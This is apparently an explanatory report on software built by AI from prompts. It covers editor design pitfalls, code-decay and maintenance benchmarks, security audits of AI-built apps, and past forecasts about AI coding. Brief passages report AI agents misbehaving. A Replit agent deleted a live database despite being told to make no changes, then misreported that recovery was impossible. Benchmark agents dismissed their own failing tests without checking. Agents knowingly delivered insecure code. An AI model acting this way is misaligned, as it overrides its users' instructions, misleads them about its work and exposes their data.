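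If the code leaves out the division by the zoom, it looks for a shape at 400 across and 200 down and probably finds nothing. The division changes nothing at 100 percent zoom, so an agent that tests only at that zoom level will miss the error.

A model can avoid part of the problem by drawing in SVG, a web format for vector graphics. The browser then tracks each shape and identifies which one the user clicked. The program still has to convert distances while the user drags, or a shape at 200 percent zoom will move twice as fast as the pointer.

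### Undo

In the simplest form of undo, the program puts a copy of the whole drawing on a pile before each change. When the user presses undo, the program moves the current drawing to a second pile, in case the user wants to redo the change, and brings back the top copy from the first. Any new change empties the second pile, because those drawings no longer follow from the present one. A program can instead store each change with its opposite, such as "move the box 50 right" and "move the box 50 left".

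Keeping copies of the drawing works well for undo in a sign editor. A drawing with 200 shapes, at 200 bytes each, takes 40 kilobytes, so 100 copies need four megabytes. A 12-megapixel photograph takes about 48 megabytes when open for editing, so 100 copies would need 4.8 gigabytes. A prompt for an editor "with undo" is therefore much more demanding when the editor is for photos than when it is for drawings.

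A browser reports a drag as a stream of small movements. If the program saves a copy for undo at every movement, the user may have to press undo 40 times to put a box back. The program should save once, at the start of the drag. An automated test can miss this fault if it moves the box in a single jump, because that produces only one movement to undo.

The other mistake is to copy the list of shapes but not the shapes themselves. Both lists then point to the same box, so when she moves it, the "old" drawing changes too, and undo appears to do nothing. She would notice either fault within minutes and could describe it without technical terms, but asking the AI to fix it would take a second prompt.

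Shared editing makes undo much harder. If a user and her assistant work on a sign together, she expects undo to reverse her own last change. Restoring a saved copy of the whole drawing would also erase whatever he had done since. The program would have to store individual changes and who made them, which means replacing the simple undo rather than extending it.

### Who could rely on the editor

As a personal tool, the editor has a good chance of working. If 20 test plans cover everything she needs, and each has the 98 percent chance of passing that the best models reached on ViBench 2.0, all 20 would pass about two times in three. This is only a rough guide, but she doesn't need a perfect result. She can manage without snapping, and if undo fails, she can submit the same prompt again for a few dollars or less.

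A *shared tool* has to work for the Saturday assistant too, who will press keys she never pressed and may use another computer. It needs proper files, protection against accidental deletion and text that he can read. She could ask for all of this in her first prompt if she thought of it, but most of these needs become apparent only when a second person starts using the editor.

Claude Design shows how much a *professional replacement* would still need. In December 2026 it had no version history, and Anthropic cautioned that editing by two people at once might not work reliably. Placing a new shape also required a mouse or trackpad. These gaps may reflect Anthropic's priorities more than any technical limit. Still, a shop owner's one-paragraph prompt is unlikely to produce a tool without them when a company with some of the best models has not yet filled them in its own product. *How the product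 designer who built Claude Design uses it* describes how the product began as a small internal prototype by a professional designer, which a team then developed.

Someone who needs precision is probably better off asking for a plugin than a whole editor. Figma already has selection, undo, zoom and export, so they only have to describe the missing function, such as filling a sign template from a price list.

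### Judgement and control

Designers argue that producing screens was never the hard part. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes field research for a chain of convenience stores with petrol pumps. Customers felt guilty about leaving their cars at the pump while they waited for food. The chain's app therefore let them order ahead so that the food would be ready when they arrived. The article argues that a design process run purely by AI would have missed this "pump anxiety".

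Spatie, a web agency, complains in *How AI is changing (the way I do) UX* that clients arrive with polished AI prototypes that cover only the case in which everything goes well. The prototypes have no screens for an error, an empty list or a slow connection. In the sign editor, the missing screen might be the one she needs when she opens a damaged file. Qt, a software company, cites Nielsen Norman Group's view that AI can already replace designers who merely assemble standard parts, but cannot replace taste, knowledge of the context or careful judgement.

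Prompts alone also give users limited control. Claude Design lets them drag, align and nudge elements by a single pixel, so even a product built around conversation needs manual controls. Anthropic advises users to avoid comments like "This doesn't look right" and to request something exact, such as eight pixels between form fields, but a non-designer often can't be that specific.

But many people need neither fine judgement nor fine control. The shop owner wants a sign with the right price in large letters, and it won't matter if it's a few pixels off. The researchers at the petrol pumps had to go out and observe strangers, while she watches her customers every day and knows which shelf they squint at. The argument from field research is therefore strongest when people design for users they never meet, and much weaker when they design for their own shop.

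Some designers now do part of their work without traditional design tools. One at the trading firm Jane Street builds prototypes with Claude and has skipped Figma for some new applications. This supports the reply on control more than the one on judgement, because a trained designer can recognise a bad layout and ask for the right correction. The shop owner, who lacks that training, can best check the design by printing one sign, putting it on the shelf and seeing whether customers can read the price.

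## 2025 to 2026: what happens to the software after the first day

A label tool that prints correctly today may fail next spring even if nobody edits it, because the things it depends on change.

Suppose the shop owner's tool gets its barcodes from a free online service. If the service changes the format of its replies or starts to require a key, her labels will print without barcodes. The hosting company may also suspend the tool when the bank card on file expires.

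Software can also break more slowly, as its data grows. Browsers usually limit the simplest kind of storage to about five megabytes per website. A list of 2,000 products at 100 bytes each takes up 0.2 megabytes, so she wouldn't notice the limit. But if she later adds a 200-kilobyte photo to each product, she will run out of space after about 25 photos.

Even if nothing breaks, people ask for new features. The Saturday assistant wants a button for sale prices, and customers want the price per metre on rolls of chain. Each request means changing code that already works.

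### What maintenance costs, and who pays

Lientz and Swanson gave the classic estimate of this work in *Software Maintenance Management* (1980). They surveyed 487 organisations, whose programming staff spent about half their time on maintenance. About a fifth of that maintenance was fixing faults, and the largest part, around 42 percent, was improvements that users had asked for. The survey measured shares of a department's work, so it doesn't give the lifetime cost of any one program, and it predates AI programming tools.

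In those organisations a professional did the work and the employer paid. When the maker can't read the code, she has to notice the fault, describe it to an AI and check the repair. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes how agents do most of the design and coding, but many leave security review, deployment and maintenance to a user who may not know how to do them.

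Upkeep may still take little money or time. If the shop owner asks for six changes a year, and each costs a dollar in model fees and takes half an hour to check, she spends six dollars and three hours a year. That estimate assumes an AI can keep changing the same program without spoiling it.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, 196 checkpoints in all. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code. It doesn't see the previous conversation or any of the tests.

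In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code, the fourth makes automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. If the agent relies on assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has to undo them in the second and fifth. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise it.

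The researchers scored correctness in three ways:

- *Core*: the program passes the tests for features that the new specification states or shows.
- *Isolated*: it passes all the new checkpoint's tests, including those for unusual input and errors.
- *Strict*: it also passes every test from earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score of the 15 models, at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. Its isolated score was 28.1 percent and its core score 66.8 percent. No model passed all the checkpoints in any problem.

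The wide gap between the core and strict scores means that the requested features often worked but some edge case did not. Strict scoring also counts unfixed mistakes from earlier checkpoints, so an agent that misses one unusual case at the second checkpoint and never fixes it fails every later checkpoint too, however good its new work is.

### Two measures of decay

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. The first measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). It starts from a standard count called cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in the function. Each function then gets a "mass":

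mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Say a label tool has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and three small functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √16 = 20. The total mass is 260, so erosion is 200 ÷ 260, or 0.77. Anyone changing how the tool prints prices will probably have to work inside the large function, where a change can easily affect something else.

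The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. An agent that needs to format a price in four places might write the same ten lines in each. If the shop later switches currency, someone has to find and change all four copies.

Erosion rose during 77 percent of the runs and verbosity during 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines.

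For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. The human projects ranged from hobby programs to major frameworks, and quality varied little with popularity.

Erosion also grew about five times as much per step in the agents' code as in the typical human project. This comparison is less reliable, because each agent step was a checkpoint that added a feature, while a step in a human project was one saved change, which could be a tiny correction. Human code also got worse, but less often, with erosion rising in 53 percent of the projects.

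### Tidier code did not pass more tests

Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid. With it, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But its strict score also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points, and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed the same. The comparison slightly favours the plain prompt, because the plain prompt's figures come from each model's best run. Even so, the results don't suggest that cleaner code improved correctness, as it should have if tangled code was making the agents fail. Across the models, the prompt made the code cleaner at the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse at each step.

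Decay matters to a shop owner who never reads the code only if it makes the next change fail or cost more. The benchmark offers little evidence that decay causes failures, at least within eight steps. The last checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much as the first, but decay may not be the reason, since programs also get longer as they gain features. Decay matters more to a professional who inherits the code and has to understand a 240-line function before changing it safely.

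### Whether the decay is shrinking

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public leaderboard for the test, includes newer models. Effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses.

| Code written by | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high effort | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
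| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| People (473 projects) | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has clearly fallen. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is less repetitive than the average human project, if the leaderboard applies the same rules as the paper. The leaderboard lists 205 rules, while the paper has 137. Erosion has improved less. At medium effort, both new models write code as tangled as Claude Opus 4.5's, and even at its best, GPT-6 Astra writes more tangled code than GPT-5.5. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the code now gets worse more slowly.

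With extra effort, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much tidier code but got a slightly lower strict score, at about four times the price. This fits the earlier finding that tidiness and correctness don't rise together.

Strict scores have barely moved. GPT-6 Astra met the standard at 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3-Codex, which led Vibe Code Bench in March with 61.8 percent, scores 11.2 percent here. Besides requiring models to extend old code, this test allows no failures within a checkpoint, while Vibe Code Bench can pass a workflow with a failed step. A model can therefore become much better at building new applications and still miss some unusual case in almost every long project.

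### Mistakes that nobody reports

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tencent, looked more closely at why later changes fail. They took 73 features from the histories of real software projects and had ten agents build each one in 2 to 10 stages, following the order its developers had used. The specifications stated each stage's requirements, down to names and error messages. Nobody told the agents whether a stage had passed.

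The agents passed the first stage 62.7 percent of the time, but the whole feature worked at the end in 28.5 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 83.6 percent for the first stage and 49.3 percent for the whole feature. On features with five or more stages, the agents succeeded in 1.5 percent of runs.

Much of that fall comes from having to pass several stages in a row. When every earlier stage had passed, agents passed the next one 70.1 percent of the time. The features had 3.6 stages on average, so the chance of passing them all is roughly 0.627 × 0.701^2.6, or 25 percent, close to the actual result. The pass rate when all earlier stages had passed also showed no downward trend from the second stage to the fourth and beyond, so sound code did not become harder to extend as it grew, at least over these lengths.

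Mistakes that agents left uncorrected led to later failures. Agents got the new behaviour right 70.2 percent of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6 percent after one that had failed. Some of that gap could arise because some features are hard at every stage, but a similar gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9 percent contained a fault left over from an earlier one. Agents rarely broke something that had worked before.

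In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier fault. Agents were also poor judges of their own work, much like the spreadsheet authors in Panko's experiments. In 367 stages, one of the agent's own tests was failing at the end. The agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of these stages, and checked that explanation against the original code in only 23.

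Agents repaired an earlier fault in 34 of the 50 cases where they detected it. This is encouraging for someone who can't program, because she can report the faults she sees. If the barcode is missing, she should say so before asking for sale prices. But she can't report a fault she hasn't noticed, such as a discount that rounds the wrong way.

Larger upgrades are harder. *ROADMAPBENCH* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an old version of a well-known open-source project and asked them to add everything new in the next release. The typical upgrade changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files. The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed 39.1 percent of the 115 upgrades. Counting partly finished upgrades, it completed 69 percent of the work, weighted by difficulty. It also finished 9 of the 14 upgrades to interface and graphics software, the category closest to design tools.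 People had written the code in these projects, so the failures can't be due to decay in AI-written code. The result is from May 2026, and the models in FeatureArc are newer.

### Repair it or start again

People often reply that maintenance matters less when software is so easy to replace. If the label tool becomes a mess, a better model can repair or rewrite it. Chen quotes Wang Xiaoyi, a management professor at Zhejiang University, who says software is turning from an asset that needs long-term upkeep into something people use and throw away.

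If one sentence can describe a tool, rebuilding it next year with a stronger model is probably easier than maintaining the old code. Building a whole application on Vibe Code Bench cost between five cents and about $22 in model fees, and each year's models build better applications. Claude Opus 5.5 also rebuilt Rašić's games faster and more cheaply than its predecessor had two months earlier.

Rewriting a tool gets harder as small changes accumulate. Suppose the shop owner has asked for 20 changes over two years, including a wider margin for one printer and a rule that chain is priced by the metre. A new version needs all 20, but they may be recorded only in old chats and the code. Any she forgets will bring back a problem she had already solved. She also has to move her product list across and test everything again, and testing can take far longer than building, as it did with the school-trips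 application.

She could give the old code to the new model and ask it to preserve everything the program does. This is reasonable, and the repairs in FeatureArc suggest it can work when somebody points out what is wrong. But neither SlopCodeBench nor FeatureArc tested it directly, because each agent extended its own code rather than a weaker model's. An experiment that gave decayed programs to stronger models would settle much of the argument.

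### How many AI-built applications are insecure

Security faults shouldn't be left for next year's model to fix, because strangers may find them first. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* is the most thorough audit. Its three researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which an AI tool, either Claude Code or Lovable, had written at least 90 percent of the code. They picked 200 at random from the 984 that were live web applications. AI agents searched these for weaknesses, and a weakness counted only if two of the researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

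They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, rated about two-thirds of them high or critical, and found at least one in 91 percent of the applications. In 64 percent, the application failed to check properly who was allowed to see or change something. Even the 15 applications with at most 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each.

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from breaking a rule that the user had never mentioned, such as the rule that passwords must be stored in scrambled form. Users rarely notice when such a rule is broken, because the application works just as well.

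The audit shows that live applications built with AI are usually insecure. It had no matching group of applications written by people, so it can't show that AI does worse than a cheap freelancer.

A second experiment tested what might help. The researchers recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had first appeared and asked an agent for the same features again, three times for each set-up:

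| Change from the basic set-up | Vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra, short prompt) | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Adding a few words to the prompt cut the rate of insecure code by more than half, while using a stronger model made no difference. The detailed prompt raised the rate, apparently because the agent followed its instructions more literally and used less judgement. Copying technical instructions they don't understand may therefore be risky for non-programmers. In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. The percentages apply only to places where an AI had already made a mistake,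 so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

Tests by the security company Veracode also show slow progress. Models passed 56 percent of the company's security tasks on average, up from 55 percent a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). The best model in the summer, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent. By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*). Veracode sells tools for finding security faults in code, so it benefits from alarming results.

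### Data left in the open

Anyone with the address can read the data in some applications without exploiting a vulnerability. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3 percent, contained sensitive company data. RedAccess also found applications that exposed personal information, including a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations and a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium.

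The number of exposed applications is uncertain. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* repeats WIRED's version, in which more than 5,000 applications had essentially no security and close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. Replit and Wix, which owns Base44, replied that a public application is not in itself a breach, and Wix said that owners had deliberately made two of the reported applications public. Lovable and Wix also complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. But Axios checked several examples itself and found, among other exposed data, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

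The 1.3 percent and the audit's 91 percent are compatible because they measure different things. RedAccess counted sensitive data that was already publicly visible, and many of the items it found presumably held nothing private. The audit counted any weakness that an expert could exploit.

According to RedAccess, some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive said changing it takes a single click, which is true but helps only people who know they need to change it.

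### Vulnerabilities traced to AI

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab look for published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Their *Vibe Security Radar* takes entries from public databases, traces each fault back through the code's history and checks whether the change that caused it carries an AI tool's signature. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases up to March 2026, of which 14 were critical and 25 high-risk. A version of the radar that runs to 24 March lists 78, with a warning that it may contain errors.

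The monthly count of vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. AI was also writing far more code by then, so the code wasn't necessarily getting less secure.

The total of 78 is small next to the 46,831 database entries that the radar had scanned. Only 24 percent of those entries, or about 11,200, came with a fix, and 78 is 0.7 percent of that number. The true share is higher because the radar misses any code whose AI signature someone has removed. The databases also mainly cover widely installed software, so nobody will publish an entry about a fault in a label tool that only one shop uses.

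### Three incidents

One of the best-known entries, from 2025, concerns Lovable. The databases behind some sites it had generated lacked adequate rules about which records each visitor could see, so people who had not logged in could obtain other users' data. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An owner who tested such a site with her own account would have seen her own records and had no reason to suspect a problem.

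In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. The agent had been able to change the database that the running application used. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping a separate database for development.

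One of the 200 applications in the audit was a live platform for a healthcare provider. It exposed a large amount of customer information because it didn't properly check who was requesting the data. A second fault would have let an outsider take full control of its server.

### What a private tool avoids

None of these leaks could happen to a label tool that runs only on the shop owner's computer, makes no network connections and stores only products and prices. Nobody else can reach it, so it doesn't need a login or access rules. It has no server, which is where the audit found 53 percent of the vulnerabilities. It also has no customer records to lose and no paid service that could run up a bill. Most causes of breakdown are gone too, because it doesn't rely on an outside service or hosting account.

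She can still lose her product list if she clears the browser's data, so she needs a backup. A wrong price is as harmful as before. The agent that builds or changes the tool may also be able to delete other files on her computer, so it is better to give it access to only one folder.

The other risks return if she puts the tool online so her assistant can use it at the second till, or adds customers' names and addresses to print delivery labels. Either change takes one short prompt, and the new version may look almost the same as the old one.

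## 2022 to 2026: forecasts made since language models began to write software

Most of the well-known forecasts since 2022 come from people who run or invest in AI companies. They usually predicted what AI would do with code and said less about who would instruct it. AI could write all code even if only programmers knew what to ask for, so these forecasts are only partly relevant to end-user software.

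### The end of programming within three years

Matt Welsh, a former computer science professor at Harvard, published an essay called "The End of Programming" at the start of 2023. According to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM, he described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. He expected people to replace most software with AI systems that are trained rather than programmed, and AI to write any simple programs they still needed. Welsh had recently co-founded a start-up that built AI tools for software teams, so he had a stake in being right.

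The essay set no deadline for any of this. The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023), a report on a talk he gave that February, included the forecast that generative AI would lead to the end of programming within three years, or by February 2026.

Trained models had not replaced ordinary programs by the deadline, so the bigger part of the forecast had failed. Prompt-to-app tools use a trained model to write an ordinary program, with a database and a web framework, so AI has increased the amount of conventional software. People had not stopped looking at code either. In the month of the deadline, many of the professionals whom Fawzy and colleagues surveyed said they still checked all of the AI's code.

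Welsh's forecast was much more accurate for simple programs. By early 2026, someone who had never written code could describe a small application and often get one that ran. But simple programs were the minor part of his argument, and few people would call this change the end of programming.

### "Everyone is a programmer now"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in Taipei in May 2023 that "everyone is a programmer now", because people only had to say something to the computer. According to Fortune (2023), he also said that "we have closed the digital divide".

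Huang's claim was about the present, and it was false when he made it. That same spring, students in the study by Lucchetti and colleagues often failed to get a working function of a few lines, even though they had completed a programming course.

The claim holds up better as a forecast for late 2026, provided it means that nearly anyone with an internet connection can get a simple program by asking for one, as the Romanian teacher did in her own language. It is still far from true that everyone does this.

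Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was just as vague when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025. He said that software on demand would be a defining feature of the new model's era. This forecast can't be scored, because it was true at once if an AI only has to produce small programs on request, but is plainly untrue if most of the software people use has to be made this way. Altman also predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks as missed.

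### A copy of TikTok in 30 seconds

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, described making software from a single prompt in a talk at Stanford that made news in August 2024. He suggested that if the United States banned TikTok, each student should tell a language model to copy it, take its users and music, add the student's preferences, build the program in 30 seconds and release it. If the program hadn't gone viral in an hour, the model should try something different (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP*).

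When the interviewer suggested this would happen "within the next year or two", Schmidt answered, "Very soon," according to Scraps from the Loft's unofficial transcript, *The Impact of AI Advancements*. On the interviewer's timeline, the forecast had to come true by August 2026.

| Part of the command | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy what the app does | Plausible for a small imitation |
| Finish in 30 seconds | No: about 3 minutes for the fastest model in Vals AI's results described earlier, 41 for the best |
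| Release it | Yes, on tools that include hosting |
| Take the users and the music | No |
| Try something else if it flops | Possible, but success is another matter |

The forecast as a whole was wrong. The best model needs about 40 minutes, roughly 80 times as long as Schmidt allowed, but the delay is a smaller obstacle than getting the users and the music, which programming skill can't supply. The transcript's commentator pointed out at the time that such content sits behind security walls. People also open TikTok because other people post there, and even a perfect copy of the program would start with no posts.

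In the same talk, Schmidt also correctly forecast that agents would arrive in the next year, which they did in early 2025. People seldom quote the condition he attached. When a student asked how AI would come to do what people want, he answered that there had to be "a way of knowing that the system succeeded". His test for a TikTok clone was crude, namely whether it went viral. The hardware shop's owner needs a more exact test, such as whether the bottom row of labels lands on the sheet.

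### Ninety percent of all code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most precise forecast of the group. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be "writing essentially all of the code" in 12 months. Fortune (2025) reports that he still expected programmers to specify conditions, so his forecast did not extend to deciding what the code should do.

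The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was due between June and September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, and simple arithmetic supports that verdict if the forecast meant all the code in the world. If programmers who didn't use AI wrote one fifth of the world's code that summer, AI's share could have been at most 80 percent. If half of all code came from teams where AI wrote 95 percent and the other half from teams where it wrote 40 percent, AI's share would have been 67.5 percent. To reach 90 percent worldwide, nearly all programmers would have had to change how they work, which takes longer than six months in banks and government departments.

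Amodei's forecast, as Fortune reports it, covered all the code produced. It looks much more accurate if limited to a few advanced companies, where a single decision can change how everyone works. His 12-month forecast can't be proved wrong, because he said only that we "may" be in such a world.

The speed of AI's progress in coding nevertheless seems to have surprised Amodei. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI in general had improved about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that in code it had gone beyond the level of professionals. He added that he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

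### A payment site from scratch

Academic researchers made a forecast that is easier to score because they specified the task. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. One task was to build a website that handles payments from a set of specifications, with no further human input. The site had to include the part that users see, the server behind it and "secure payment integration".

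Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, so about 250 people judged each one. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success by specified years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, the payment site had at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2028. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

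Vibe Code Bench comes close to testing this, because seven of its applications must take payments and send email. In March 2026 the best model scored only 30 percent on those seven. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 93.77 percent over all 50 applications. That average sets a floor for the seven. Even if the other 43 applications were perfect, the seven must have averaged *x*, where:

(43 × 100 + 7*x*) ÷ 50 = 93.77

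which gives *x* = 55.5 percent. The real figure is probably higher, since the other applications can hardly all have been perfect.

An AI can therefore build a working payment site from a good specification, about two years before the date in the survey. It is less certain that the site would be secure, because the benchmark doesn't test security and the audit of live AI-built applications found weaknesses in 91 percent of them. The forecast has come true early if "secure" means using a reputable payment service, but it is still unresolved if "secure" means that an expert can't find a way to break in.

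A forecast that comes true early isn't necessarily bad, since someone who gives even odds by 2028 also allows some chance of 2026. Other forecasts in the same survey were further off. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

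The answers also depend heavily on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Respondents who named a year when machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away. When they asked which occupation would be among the last that AI could fully automate, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, so many AI researchers apparently expected their own kind of work to be among the last automated.

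AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. Its summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Too slow or too fast

Other forecasters, like researchers, expected too little. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Many came from a panel in which AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) answer fixed questions.

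| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
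| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and by just a little. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. On that reading, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code should come true by September 2026 at the latest, but nobody seems to have measured AI's share of the world's code.

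By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and found four wrong, all because they expected too much too soon. The four were Amodei's, Altman's, one that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The two records are consistent once the differences in how they were compiled are taken into account. The scorecard covers "the loudest public predictions", a selection that favours bold claims, and rates each one as a hit or a miss. A forecast that comes true three months late therefore counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd measured how far off people were, and many of his forecasters were answering questions that someone else had set.

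*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, erred in the other direction by overestimating the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes 16 months. Todd's own range is 70 to 90 percent.

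According to Todd's review, he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now, and there have been none. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but were roughly right about how soon it would change the economy. The second result may be the most useful part of the review for end-user software, because even when AI can make a tool, shop owners first have to think of asking for one. People did take up AI at work faster than expected, as the last row of the table shows, but 5.7 percent is still a small share.

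### Projects started and software in use

The main evidence of how many people build with prompt-to-app tools comes from company figures, several of which Thorgeirsson and colleagues collected. Replit reports a community of more than 40 million users, and Lovable says its users have created more than 10 million projects. Replit's chief executive claims that 75 percent of its users never write code. If that applies to all 40 million, 30 million people use Replit without coding.

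Forty million would be an impressive number of non-programmers, but "community" may include anyone who signed up once and left. Even at face value, the figure is about half a percent of the world's population, well short of Huang's "everyone". It is also below the 56 million monthly users that Microsoft reported in 2025 for its low-code products, though the two companies may count users differently.

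Lovable's count of 10 million projects is harder to interpret because it includes abandoned attempts, duplicates and jokes as well as working applications. If the shop owner orders ten versions of her label tool and keeps only one, she adds ten projects to such a count.

Two security studies give a rough idea of how many AI-built projects go public. Auditors collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI and found that 984, or 11 percent, were live web applications. The rest were not necessarily failures, since some may have been programs that people run on their own computers. RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items from four companies' tools. If all of them came from Lovable, they would make up 3.8 percent of its projects, but a search by outsiders surely missed many public items.

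Neither clue shows whether anyone still uses the software months later. If users publish one in ten of Lovable's 10 million projects, and one in ten of those still has regular users after three months, then 100,000 are in use. If both shares are one in two, 2.5 million are in use. Lovable would report 10 million projects in either case.

A better measure would be the number of projects at least three months old that somebody used in the past week, with a separate count of those used by someone other than the maker. It would miss private tools on people's own computers, so a survey of makers would still be necessary.

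### What the old record can predict

Sceptics think the history of end-user programming already shows how the current forecasts will turn out. The analyst Joe McKendrick responded to Welsh in SmartPlanet's *It's the end of programming as we know it -- again*, arguing that developers were busier than ever despite repeated predictions of their decline. Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again* quotes his list of earlier technologies that promised to automate work or hand it to end users. The list includes fourth-generation languages and CASE tools, programs of the 1980s and 1990s meant to automate parts of software development.

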